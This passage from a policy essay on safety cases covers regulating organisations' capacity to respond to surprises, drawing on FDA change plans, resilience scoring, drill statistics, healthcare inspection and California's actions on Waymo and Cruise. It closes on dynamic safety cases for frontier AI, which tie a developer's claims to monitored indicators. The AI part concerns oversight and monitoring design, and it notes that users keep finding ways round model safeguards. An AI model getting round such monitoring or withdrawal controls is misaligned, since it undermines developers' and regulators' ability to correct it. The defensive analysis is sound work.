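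Manufacturers of medical devices often need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a device. This is awkward for software based on machine learning, which manufacturers may want to retrain regularly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the manufacturer then makes a change as the plan describes, it doesn't have to apply again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

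- The description of modifications sets out the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and what the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

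Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might state that it will retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner, and will release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set. The FDA reviews this plan before the device goes on sale. Later, the company retrains the software, runs the test and keeps the results on record. The main strength is that the company and the FDA agree on the pass mark before the test, so the company can't lower it after a disappointing result.

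Now suppose hospitals start using a new scanning technique, and the software misses strokes in the images. The company's plan can provide for monitoring that may reveal the problem, but if the plan covers only the two brands of scanner, it doesn't authorise retraining for the new technique. The company would have to consider whether it needs a new application, and hospitals would have to decide what to do about the software in the meantime. The company couldn't have avoided this by asking in advance for permission to make any necessary improvement, because the FDA wants modifications specific enough to verify and validate.

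A change control plan is therefore mostly a process claim with a pass mark. Its approval depends on knowing what the changes will be, as with the self-adaptive software whose designers classify every adaptation beforehand. To cover surprises, the company could add a response claim, such as a promise to withdraw the software from use within a day whenever the detection rate falls below a stated level, whatever the reason. Doctors would then have to read the scans without it, so the hospital would need to make sure they still could.

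### What a general-purpose system lacks

FLEX and the banking rules work without a list of causes because the operator knows which function it must preserve, has a limited time to restore it, and can test whether its people and equipment are fast enough. A general-purpose AI model fits this pattern badly because people use it for anything from homework to running other software.

AI differs from these cases most in the function that a response should protect. When nuclear fuel overheats or bank customers can't make payments, something has visibly stopped working. An AI model can do harm while working normally, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network, and restoring its service would then make matters worse. Its developer would do better to name a control function, such as the ability to cut off a user or withdraw the model. Stopping a model is in one respect easier than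 cooling a reactor, which keeps producing heat after it shuts down. But the developer can't withdraw copies that other people hold, and switching off a model that hospitals or banks depend on could also cause harm.

Setting the time limit is just as difficult, because AI developers have no equivalent of decay heat to help them calculate how soon the misuse of a model will hurt someone. A developer could choose a tolerance by judgement, as banks do, but banks have decades of outages to learn from and can often compensate customers for a late payment. Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents don't help set the limit, since a company can report an incident on time long after the harm is done.

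Testing carries over best. A developer can hold an unannounced drill and measure how long its staff take to withdraw a model from every service that offers it, much as nuclear operators timed their crews. The result would be evidence of how quickly staff can withdraw a model, but not of whether anyone would notice in time that they needed to.

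## What counts as evidence of adaptive capacity

A response claim is about a future event, so the operator has to support it with evidence from the past or present. It can ask its staff how well the organisation copes, stage emergencies and time the response, or cite real emergencies it has handled. Asking the staff is the cheapest option, and Hollnagel designed a tool for it.

### Scoring the four potentials

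The tool is the Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG), which Hollnagel first called the Resilience Analysis Grid. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, starts with one broad question about each potential. For the potential to respond, the question is how ready the organisation is, and how quickly and efficiently it can act, when something unexpected happens. The assessor picks one of six ratings, from "excellent" to "missing", with the help of more detailed questions, such as how fast the organisation can respond and how long it can keep responding. The detailed questions on monitoring cover how the organisation knows its indicators are valid, those on anticipation cover how many years ahead it looks, and those on learning cover whether it studies successes as well as failures. Hollnagel wants the ratings to describe how the organisation normally works, not how its recent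 accidents turned out.

Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, describes how analysts turn the answers into scores. They define the system, adapt the standard questions with people who know the work, and have staff answer them, for instance on a five-point scale. They combine the ratings in a star plot, a chart with an axis for each thing rated.

Combining the ratings can hide what a regulator most needs to know. Suppose the invented water company asks 20 operators whether they could stop the supply at once. The 18 who work days answer 5 out of 5. The two who work nights have to ring a manager first, so they answer 1. The average is 4.6, even though the company can't stop the supply promptly at night. Separate scores for each group would reveal the problem. Patriarca shows separate scores in a star plot from a neuroanaesthesia department, with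 one line for doctors in training and another for staff doctors.

The questions in that department related only indirectly to emergencies. To measure anticipation, the researchers asked how often people had worked on improvement projects, and how interested and informed they were about research in their setting. The trainees scored higher on research, and Patriarca reasons that keeping up with research helps them foresee trouble. That may be true, but nobody in the example checked whether the doctors who followed research coped better when an operation went wrong.

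Other researchers have adapted the grid for particular workplaces, including emergency departments and hospital wards. *Resilience engineering to assess risks for the air traffic management system* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2016) proposes a version called RAG-SAT (SAT stands for State Assessment Tool). It is partly quantitative, and links resilience to the state of the air traffic system and then to its exposure to risk. A regulator would find this more useful than a star plot, since a safety case is about risk. But the paper takes an "explorative conceptual perspective", so the method still needs testing.

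Before relying on any of these scores, a regulator would want to know whether the same staff would give the same answers a month later, and whether organisations with high scores go on to cope better. *The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare* (Dirkx, 2025), a master's thesis, tested the more basic question of whether health workers felt able to answer Hollnagel's 39 original questions. Of the 32 people who began the survey, 18 rated at least one question and 11 finished. They mostly found the questions relevant and answerable, but for five of the ten questions on monitoring, fewer than half said they could answer. Seven other people contacted Dirkx to say they had given up because the questions were too hard to understand.

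The sample is tiny, and the people who stayed were probably those most comfortable with the theory. Still, the dropouts suggest that an unadapted grid would partly measure how familiar staff are with resilience engineering. Adapting the questions to each workplace, as Hollnagel intended, should help, but then hospitals would answer different questions and a regulator couldn't compare their scores.

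The evidence that RAG scores predict performance is weaker still. In *Resilience Engineering*, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) reviewed their field's first 20 years. They report that Hollnagel based the four potentials on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data, and that healthcare still needs validated frameworks. Their review, which they say is not systematic, mentions no study in which RAG scores predicted how an organisation later coped. In *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel concedes that an organisation may have the potentials and still fail to realise them when needed.

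Researchers could test whether RAG scores predict how well organisations cope with emergencies. *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) describes a large study of shipping in which researchers surveyed crews anonymously about safety culture, in order to compare the answers with accidents, near misses and critical reports from the authorities. If the answers correlated well with these records, low scores could serve as an early warning. A similar study of RAG would have to follow organisations for years and cover enough emergencies to distinguish those that cope well from those that cope badly.

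Until then, a high score is mainly the staff's opinion of their own organisation, and they would answer less honestly if a licence depended on it. Individual answers are more useful than the total. If the night operators say they can't stop the supply, the regulator has a specific defeater to follow up. The company can answer the question about response speed by timing its responses.

### Counting successful exercises

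Suppose the water company stages a contamination alarm and checks whether its staff cut off the supply within the promised five hours. If the true chance of success is R each time, and the exercises are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The company wants to claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C. It has done enough exercises once a company that only just reached R would have had a chance of no more than 1 − C of such a clean run:

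**Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

After 30 successes in a row, setting R³⁰ equal to 0.05 gives R = 0.905. At 95% confidence, the company could still be failing in up to 9.5% of cases. Higher claims quickly become impractical:

| Reliability claimed | Successes in a row needed for 95% confidence | Time needed at one exercise a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 2½ years |
| 95% | 59 | About 5 years |
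| 99% | 299 | About 25 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 250 years |

The 95% confidence figure means that a company less reliable than claimed would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean run. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the company is reliable. Any failure raises the number of exercises needed, and with one failure, a claim of 99% reliability requires 473 in total. The company therefore has to say beforehand which exercises will count, so that it can't later call a failed one a rehearsal.

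A nuclear plant that holds its FLEX drill once every eight years would need 240 years to collect 30 successes. Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes deaths no more often than the average American driver.

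These numbers also hold only if each exercise is an independent test. If the company has five crews and runs six exercises with each, it has 30 results. But if success depends only on who is in the crew, a crew that succeeds once will always succeed, and the 30 results are no stronger evidence than five. Even if all five crews succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Repeating a scenario with people who remember it weakens the evidence in much the same way.

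### Whether the next emergency will resemble the exercises

The formula also requires the exercises to be representative. Bishop and colleagues say that the cases an assessor uses to infer a probability must have the same distribution as the future cases it will apply to. Their example is that driving in summer is a poor sample for predicting how a car will behave in winter. A car maker can solve this by testing in winter. The water company, however, can base its exercises only on emergencies its planners can imagine, and it needs adaptive capacity because they can't imagine them all.

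Engineers who test computers have a similar difficulty. They use the term "coverage factor" for the chance that a system handles a disturbance when one occurs. If disturbances occur f times a year and the coverage factor is c, the system fails (1 − c) × f times a year. Engineers can estimate c by causing hundreds of disturbances in a laboratory, then use that estimate where disturbances are rarer. Strigini warns that the estimate holds only for the same types of disturbance, or the same mix of types, because a system may handle one type well and another badly.

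Suppose the water company completes 299 exercises and so supports a failure rate of at most 1% for the kinds of contamination its planners can imagine. Suppose also that one real emergency in ten is of a kind they can't imagine, and that the company fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as 5.9%, with 0.9 points from the emergencies its planners can imagine and 5 points from the others. Running ten times as many exercises would cut the 0.9 points to 0.09 but leave the 5 points unchanged. In practice, nobody knows how common the unimagined emergencies are or how often the company would fail in them, and the exercises can't measure either.

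Making the exercises harder doesn't reliably solve this. Strigini points out that stressful conditions can't be ranked on a single scale, so a system that performs well under severe stress may do worse under conditions that look milder. A crew that deals quickly with a large, foul-smelling chemical spill could miss a slow leak that nobody can smell. Packing many emergencies into a short time also changes the people in the test, who may be more alert or more tired than usual.

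An exercise is still good evidence that certain precautions are in place. If the crew shuts the valves in an hour, then the valves work, the crew knows where they are, and somebody had the authority to send the crew. These capability claims remain useful even when the cause of the emergency is new.

### What a good record supports

One advantage of real emergencies over exercises is that nobody at the company designed them. The question is how well a run of emergencies without harm predicts future outcomes.

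Bishop and colleagues calculate how far into the future an operator can have the required confidence that nothing will go wrong, given its record so far. This is a more modest goal than proving a tiny failure rate for all time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft. When the authorities certify it, they need enough confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft that will be flying by then. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports operating a larger fleet for the next six months.

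The result depends heavily on what the assessor believed at the start. For a system that has run for ten years at a constant scale without a mishap, the method gives 95% confidence in another 50 years without one if the assessor was 92% sure beforehand that the system contained no fault that could cause a mishap. If the assessor was only 7% sure, the same record gives 95% confidence in less than five more months without a mishap.

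Bishop and colleagues think a high starting confidence is plausible for a very simple safety system, such as one that stops a mine vehicle when it approaches an obstacle. It isn't plausible for a hospital or a water company, which can fail in countless ways. Bishop and colleagues also outline a version for more complex systems, in which the assessor only has to be confident that the chance of failure is below some small number. In that version, no amount of failure-free operation can show that the chance is even lower, so the operator has to provide other evidence.

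The method also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how little old evidence can add after a change. In its example, a self-driving vehicle moves to a new setting and completes 200 scenarios there without failure, which gives 84.4% confidence in its safety. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%, where it levels off. This was a favourable case, because adverse scenarios were less common in the new setting than in the old one. A claim of adaptive capacity, by contrast, covers conditions that may be worse than any the operator has experienced.

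An operating record without surprises is also the wrong kind of evidence for adaptive capacity, because the operator has had no chance to show that it can handle them. Strigini (2025) argues, in slides for a workshop, that "surprise-free operation under strict monitoring" rightly reassures people that a system is safe, and it does. But to support a claim about adaptive capacity, an operator needs a record of surprises, including how it handled each one and how close it came to failing. Handling thirty surprises in a row would support the same 9.5% limit as thirty exercises, but few operators have had thirty comparable ones.

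It can be hard to tell whether an operator handled a surprise well. If a water company cuts off a contaminated supply and nobody falls ill, the crew may have prevented illness, or the contaminant may have been harmless. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss the same problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, for vehicles with a safety monitor that can brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

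The log's level of detail also matters. A monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The water company's log should therefore separate needless shutdowns from missed contamination. Staff should also enter each surprise when it begins, because if they wait until it is over, they may record the ones that ended well as routine.

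### Survivors and shrinking margins

If 100 water companies each have a 10% chance of a disaster every year, about 35 of them will have clean records after ten years, even though all 100 were equally dangerous. If only those 35 apply to renew their licences, every applicant the regulator sees will seem to cope well. The regulator may even recommend the habits they share to other companies, when the clean records were due to luck.

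Research on successful organisations carries the same risk. Strigini describes a much-cited study of flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, which had a remarkably good safety record. The researchers highlighted features such as overlapping responsibilities, extra staff, and authority for low-ranking people to make local decisions. These features plausibly helped, but finding out would also require looking for organisations with the same features and a bad safety record.

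A record can also keep improving while the capacity behind it shrinks. Suppose the water company had three standby crews twelve years ago and has since cut two, each time citing the quiet years in which they were never needed. It has now gone twelve years without an illness, its longest run ever, but has only a third of its former standby crews.

An organisation can lose adaptive capacity without the loss showing in its budget. Strigini notes that an organisation can keep the same roles, machinery and procedures and still change a great deal as its staff leave or age. He adds that a period without accidents may make people less alert. Hollnagel observes that few organisations make a sustained effort to monitor themselves, particularly after a long period of stability.

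Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is an example of a slow decline. In January 2000, the part that held the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser broke, and all 88 people on board died. According to Patriarca, the accident report also described organisational practices, gaps in regulation and a lack of redundancy that people had come to accept as normal over the years.

A regulator should therefore give more weight to recent events than to old ones, and ask what resources the operator had when it handled them. If a company used three crews to contain its last serious contamination and now has only one crew, that success is weak evidence that it could contain another.

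### Whether exercises can test general abilities

Resilience engineers can reply that exercises test abilities every emergency calls for, such as noticing that something is wrong, passing on information, settling who is in charge and finding spare people, so an exercise doesn't have to resemble the next emergency. If the operator varies the exercises and doesn't announce them, staff can't rehearse for a particular scenario, so good results must come from more general abilities. Studies of everyday work would add many more observations.

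This answers part of the objection. The crew closes the same valves whatever the contaminant, so timed closures are evidence about the time to act even when the cause is new. The same is largely true of the time to decide, as long as staff find the alarm believable. An unannounced exercise also tests whether people are free and awake, which an announced one can't do. Unannounced exercises on live equipment carry their own risks. Strigini's examples of surprises include Chernobyl, where staff had overridden the safety systems for a test.

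The reply is weaker for detection, because whoever plans the exercise will choose a warning sign they already recognize. An exercise can show that operators respond to an odd reading, but not that an unknown contaminant would produce one.

It is also uncertain how general these abilities are. Strigini quotes the sociologist Ron Westrum, who argued that an organisation good at recovering isn't necessarily good at foresight, and that resilience in one kind of situation may not extend to another. An operator could test this by having an outsider write 30 scenarios of very different kinds. The operator's teams would practise on half of them and meet the rest unprepared. If the teams that did best on the practised half also did best on the others, that would be evidence of a general ability. If the results didn't carry over, the exercises would mostly have measured practice. The test would still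 be limited to scenarios that somebody was able to think of.

Everyday work provides many observations. If a senior doctor arrived within the promised 20 minutes at all of the hospital's 2,900 or so night calls in a year, the formula would put the failure rate at no more than about 0.1%. But these are mostly ordinary nights. Strigini describes how the resilience engineers David Woods and John Wreathall compare an organisation to a metal bar under load. At first the bar stretches evenly, as a hospital does when its staff cover extra patients by working longer hours under the usual procedures. Beyond a certain load, the hospital can cope only by reorganising, for example by bringing in people from elsewhere or changing how it works. Observing the first stage doesn't show how well the hospital would manage the second, or whether its managers would recognise that they had reached it.

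An operator could design exercises to find that point. The water company could simulate one emergency, then two at once, then three, until its crews missed the five-hour limit. The number of simultaneous emergencies at which they fail measures their reserves, and it depends less on the details of any scenario than a series of passes does. Strigini finds that measures of how much disturbance a system can take usually remain valid when conditions change, at least for technical systems whose limits engineers can determine from the design. An organisation's limit is harder to find, and it changes as staff come and go.

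Bloomfield and Rushby call resilience to events beyond the design basis the "more formidable challenge", and warn that adding resources and variety to meet it can make a system more expensive and worse at handling ordinary faults. So an operator would want to know whether such rough evidence is worth collecting.

A calculation in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) suggests that adaptive capacity can be argued to a regulator in a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that a new system has a one in a billion chance of failing catastrophically each time it is used. An assessor is 99% sure that the claim is correct, but thinks that if the claim is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. The assessor's upper estimate of the risk is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is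 wrong. Claiming a chance of failure ten times lower would hardly change the estimate.

If the probability of a failure that the safety case missed is one in 100,000, a response that contained nine out of ten such failures would cut the probability of an uncontained one to one in a million. The operator could demonstrate that 90% reliability with 95% confidence through 29 consecutive successful exercises, rather than thousands. However, the exercises would have to represent the failures that the safety case missed, so the people who wrote it are the wrong people to design them.

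## What a regulator can audit

A safety case needs evidence that someone outside the organisation can check. Leistikow and Bal (2020), in *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple*, consider what this would mean for Safety-II in healthcare. Leistikow worked at the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate and Bal at Erasmus University Rotterdam. They point out that most research on Safety-II is about front-line staff and clinical leaders, and hardly mentions regulators. They take five ideas from Safety-II and work out what each would require of a healthcare provider and its inspector:

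| Safety-II idea | What the provider shows | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety means that as much as possible goes right | What it counts as "right", and whether it is improving | Agrees with the provider on what is "right", and watches staff at work |
| Managers keep up the capacity to respond to surprises | Structures and processes for responding to unforeseen situations | Talks to the board, then visits to see whether its account matches the work |
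| People are a resource, not a risk | Teamwork, access to senior managers and "joy in work" | Discusses how the provider enables staff to notice problems and speak up |
| Investigators study how things usually go right | What went wrong, as well as how things usually go right | Judges whether the investigation explains the event and looks for ways to strengthen resilience |
| Danger comes from variation that nobody can monitor or control | How it monitors and controls variation in its performance | Encourages or requires systems that do this |

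"Right" is harder to define than "wrong". Harm usually shows that something went wrong, but a driver can drive dangerously for years without an accident. A surgeon and a patient may also disagree about whether an operation succeeded. Inspectors in England, Scotland and the Netherlands use the Short Observational Framework for Inspection to watch how staff care for people with dementia. They see work-as-done directly, but mostly on ordinary days.

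The second idea is closest to adaptive capacity. In care for disabled people, the Dutch replaced preset indicators with an annual quality report that has no fixed format. Inspectors assess the report and use it to start a conversation with the provider. Several providers soon began writing their own guidelines for the report. Leistikow and Bal take this as a sign that the providers were uneasy without a structure.

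For the third idea, the inspectorate required providers to offer peer support to staff involved in serious adverse events. According to its internal data, 40% of investigation reports mentioned peer support in 2013 and 100% did by 2016.

Leistikow and Bal think the fourth idea fits regulation least well. In their example, nobody carries out an ultrasound that a doctor ordered, which delays the diagnosis, and the patient dies. A pure Safety-II investigator would ask why ultrasounds usually get done. The public would probably see this as dodging responsibility, so Leistikow and Bal recommend also asking why this one was missed. Some hospitals in Denmark, Australia and the Netherlands are trying FRAM, the method from the air traffic project, for the Safety-II part.

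For the fifth, they suggest quality registries, which collect data on how patients with a certain disease or treatment fare. When the inspectorate linked its national quality indicators to these registries, hospitals across the country adopted the bowel cancer surgery registry within two years. But the Dutch abandoned their Parkinson registry in 2019 because it took too much administrative work and staff reported so poorly that nobody could use the results to improve care or choose a provider. Constant monitoring uses up staff time, as do the extra checks that NHS inquiries recommend.

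### From compliance to consistency

Leistikow and Bal expect regulators to shift their focus from whether the provider follows the rules (compliance) to whether the board's account of the work matches what staff do (consistency).

This suits adaptive capacity because the inspector can prove the board wrong without a list of hazards. Suppose the board of the invented water company says that any operator on duty can stop the supply without asking, but two of its 20 operators, who work nights, still have to ring a manager first. An inspector who interviews five operators at random has a 55% chance of missing both of them. An inspector who visits at three in the morning and asks whoever is on duty will find out at once. In this kind of audit, when inspectors visit and whom they ask matter more than how many people they interview.

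However, a consistent account can describe an inadequate organisation. If the board admitted that its night staff couldn't stop the supply, its account would match the work, but the town would be no safer. The inspector therefore also needs a threshold, such as the five-hour limit for cutting off the supply. Leistikow and Bal partly accept this, since they would have regulators ask whether a provider achieves "minimum levels" of what is right.

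Regulation can probably never rest on Safety-II alone. Regulators have to let professionals adapt to local conditions, but patients, politicians and the public also have to trust regulators to step in when care falls short and the provider fails to learn.

### Whether hospitals use the freedom to adapt

ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety regulator, takes a more relaxed view. Its guidance to licence holders describes resilience through Hollnagel's four potentials and says there is "nothing particular mysterious" about it, because a resilient organisation applies good safety management thoroughly and consistently. It suggests they ask themselves, for example, whether people from different departments meet to discuss safety trends, and whether lessons from events reach everyday procedures.

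An inspector could check both points from minutes and procedures, but the points support only process claims. ARPANSA's description also barely distinguishes adaptive capacity from good management. A regulator who accepted that description would have trouble telling when a well-managed organisation had never prepared to cope without its procedures.

Leistikow and Bal argue that regulation and resilience have much in common, and that regulation can provide structures that make a health system more resilient. They draw on Carl Macrae's 2013 chapter on reconciling the two.

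Norway tried something like this in 2017, when it introduced the Quality Improvement Regulation. The regulation requires hospital managers to plan, carry out, evaluate and correct their measures for quality and safety, but lets them choose measures that suit their own resources and risks. *Exploring links between resilience and the macro-level development of healthcare regulation* (Øyri, Braut and colleagues, including Macrae, 2020) examines why the government introduced it. *Linking resilience and regulation across system levels in healthcare* (Øyri and Wiig, 2022) combines those results with studies of inspectors and hospitals. Altogether, the researchers interviewed seven national regulators, 12 county medical officers and inspectors, and 20 hospital managers and quality advisers.

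People at all three levels welcomed the flexibility, since nobody can anticipate every event in a hospital. But the researchers found that the regulation had not changed how managers or clinicians worked, or substantially changed inspections. Managers said they had too many other duties to follow the cycle systematically, and some needed help to understand the legal terms. The government had also involved few clinicians in designing the regulation.

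Øyri and Wiig conclude that the regulation "facilitates adaptive capacity", and they take this as evidence that regulation and resilience are not opposites. Their interviews support the narrower conclusion that the regulation leaves hospitals room to adapt. A hospital allowed to adapt may still lack the spare staff to do so. The study covered only three hospitals, and the interviews took place within about two years of the regulation's introduction, so practice may have changed since.

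### How an audit can give false assurance

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that reassure people even when the reassurance is unwarranted. They call this "probative blindness" and find it in past accidents and everyday safety work. They want people to examine the probative value of such activities, meaning how much people can learn about safety from the results.

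Passing an audit is almost no evidence that a hospital could cope with a serious surprise if hospitals that couldn't cope would pass nearly as often. Suppose that half of all hospitals could cope, and that 95% of those would pass. If 90% of the others would also pass, a pass raises the chance that a hospital could cope only from 50% to 51%. If 30% of the others would pass, it raises the chance to 76%. The regulator should therefore ask how often a hospital that couldn't cope would pass. Audits that consist mainly of reading the hospital's own documents are likely to pass many such hospitals, because a hospital can write good documents without being able to cope.

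The Dutch figures on peer support show how an indicator can lose its value. In 2013, most reports didn't mention peer support, so the inspectorate could use a mention to distinguish one hospital from another. By 2016 every report mentioned it, so this was no longer possible. The requirement may well have worked, and staff may be much better supported, but an inspector would now have to ask them whether the support had helped.

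Inspectors can also create false assurance. Inspectors in the Norwegian study warned that they get only a glimpse of how a hospital manages risk, and that positive feedback could lead managers to believe everything is fine. A regulator who accepts a safety case should therefore tell the operator which parts nobody has tested.

Regulators and operators can also turn adaptation into a checklist without meaning to. A provider that doesn't know how inspectors will judge its report will look for a template, and inspectors who want to treat providers equally will welcome one. After a few years, every report might contain a similar page on responding to surprises. NHS England tells PSIRF's overseers not to set numerical targets partly for this reason. Checklists work well for things that are either present or absent, such as a second standby crew or written permission to stop the supply, but an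 inspector who wants to judge how people would handle a new situation would do better to run an unannounced exercise.

That takes expertise, which many inspectors lack. In *Regulating reliably*, Macrae (2025) counts around 126 bodies with some role in overseeing patient safety in the English NHS. Disastrous failures of care still happen, and regulators have often missed or misunderstood the early signs. Macrae holds an advisory position at CQC, so hostility to inspection is unlikely to explain this criticism.

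In the Norwegian study, both inspectors and hospital staff wanted more inspectors with professional expertise. Managers also said that inspectors' recommendations were sometimes impossible to carry out. People who have worked on a night team can best judge whether one could reorganise in an emergency, but many of them work for the hospitals being inspected. Outside reviewers of AI developers can face the same conflict between expertise and independence. Some county officials wanted to leave more of the evaluation to the hospitals, which would save staff and might motivate hospitals to learn, but would make the audit less independent.

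### Auditing by event: driverless cars in California

A regulator can also make permission to operate depend on how the operator responds to real events, as California does with driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that applies to deploy driverless cars must now describe a safety case and the evidence for it. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to consult outside experts when it reviews the case, which could help if its own staff lack the expertise.

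Some of the new rules are effectively response claims, and they cover problems exposed by a real emergency. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

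Companies now have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. Neither limit depends on what caused the emergency, and an inspector could test both with an unannounced call or message. But the two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction, and a car stuck in traffic could take much longer to leave.

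The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's operation by limiting the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or by requiring a person on board. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against only two companies. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", a restriction can take effect immediately. To have it lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has addressed the problem.

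The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026, after a problem that began in the spring. Waymo's cars had entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some by driving past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 incidents in April and May. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, notified regulators, and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June for a software update. It returned to freeways later in the year.

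On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere, affecting five of its operating areas in all (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

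A closed lane is an easily foreseen hazard, so the cars had failed at robustness. The adaptive capacity at issue was Waymo's ability to learn from the spring incidents and prevent more. Waymo had done much of what a company would promise in a process claim, since it had stopped, reported the problem and recalled its cars. An auditor could have confirmed each of those steps in the summer, but only the November incidents showed that the correction hadn't worked.

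Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV can accept that figure and still restrict freeway driving, because an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence of the risk to workers in a closed lane. City streets remained open to Waymo, so the restriction applied only where the response had failed.

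Waymo has since announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the second problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Before Waymo resumes driverless service on freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road. The first two are testable, and Potter reports that Waymo still drives on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. "Other hazards" is an open-ended category, so the DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough. It should also have someone outside Waymo design some of the test closures, because Waymo presumably tested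 its earlier correction against the kinds of closure it already knew about.

### When the first failure is severe

The DMV got its evidence from Waymo's November incursions without anyone being hurt, but that may have been luck. If one incursion in 20 injured a worker, 13 incursions would still cause no injuries about half the time (0.95¹³ = 0.51). The DMV also took six days to act after the cars entered the closure on Route 101, and a worker could have been hurt in that time.

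The DMV had a warning about Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, before the severe failure. In August 2023, according to the California State Assembly, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and were in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV thought taking away the company's permit would be too drastic, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Halving the fleet had reduced the number of cars that could be in such an accident, but had not changed what each car would do afterwards. The August incidents had given little indication that a car might drive on with a person underneath it.

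The DMV also needed an accurate account of the crash. It revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human operator, and its robotaxi service ended. A company that expects to lose everything after one bad event has a strong reason to hide it. Partial restrictions give a company less reason to do so, though perhaps not after an injury this serious.

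The DMV has also often depended on others to learn of less serious events. It knew of cars stuck in the road only through social media and news reports. Companies must now report these stops every quarter, but the DMV still relies on them to report fully.

When a regulator judges an operator by how it handles events, someone bears the harm of the first one. That may be acceptable if a car enters an empty lane, but not if a reactor melts down. For severe hazards, a regulator needs events in which failure does little damage, such as drills and small-scale trials. California requires companies to start with a safety driver in the car, who can take over when something goes wrong. An ordinary car has to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. That should reveal common faults, but if a dangerous fault appears once in a million miles, 50,000 miles of testing has only about a 5% chance of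 revealing it, so it would most likely first appear after the safety driver had gone.

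## What frontier AI developers and laws now say about future response

California's regulator could take Waymo's cars off the freeway because Waymo needs the regulator's permission to drive there. Neither EU law nor the two US state laws that deal most directly with frontier AI developers require them to get permission before releasing a model. Developers' commitments about how they will respond to future problems are mostly in documents they write and revise themselves. Researchers have proposed stricter commitments, under which a developer would have to monitor certain measurements and act on them within a set time.

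### Linking claims to measurements

A developer may retrain a model or give it new tools several times a year, and users keep finding new ways round its safeguards. A safety case that was sound on the day of release can be wrong a month later. Cârlan, Gomez, Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed a dynamic safety case, which links claims to monitored indicators and changes when an indicator crosses a set limit. They took the indicators from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, and tried the method on a template arguing that a model gives little help with cyberattacks. It works roughly like this:

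1. The developer writes the claims, arguments and evidence in a form that software can check.
2. For each claim that could become false, the developer picks an indicator and a limit.
3. Software collects the data and compares them with the limit.
4. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software flags the claim and every claim that depends on it.
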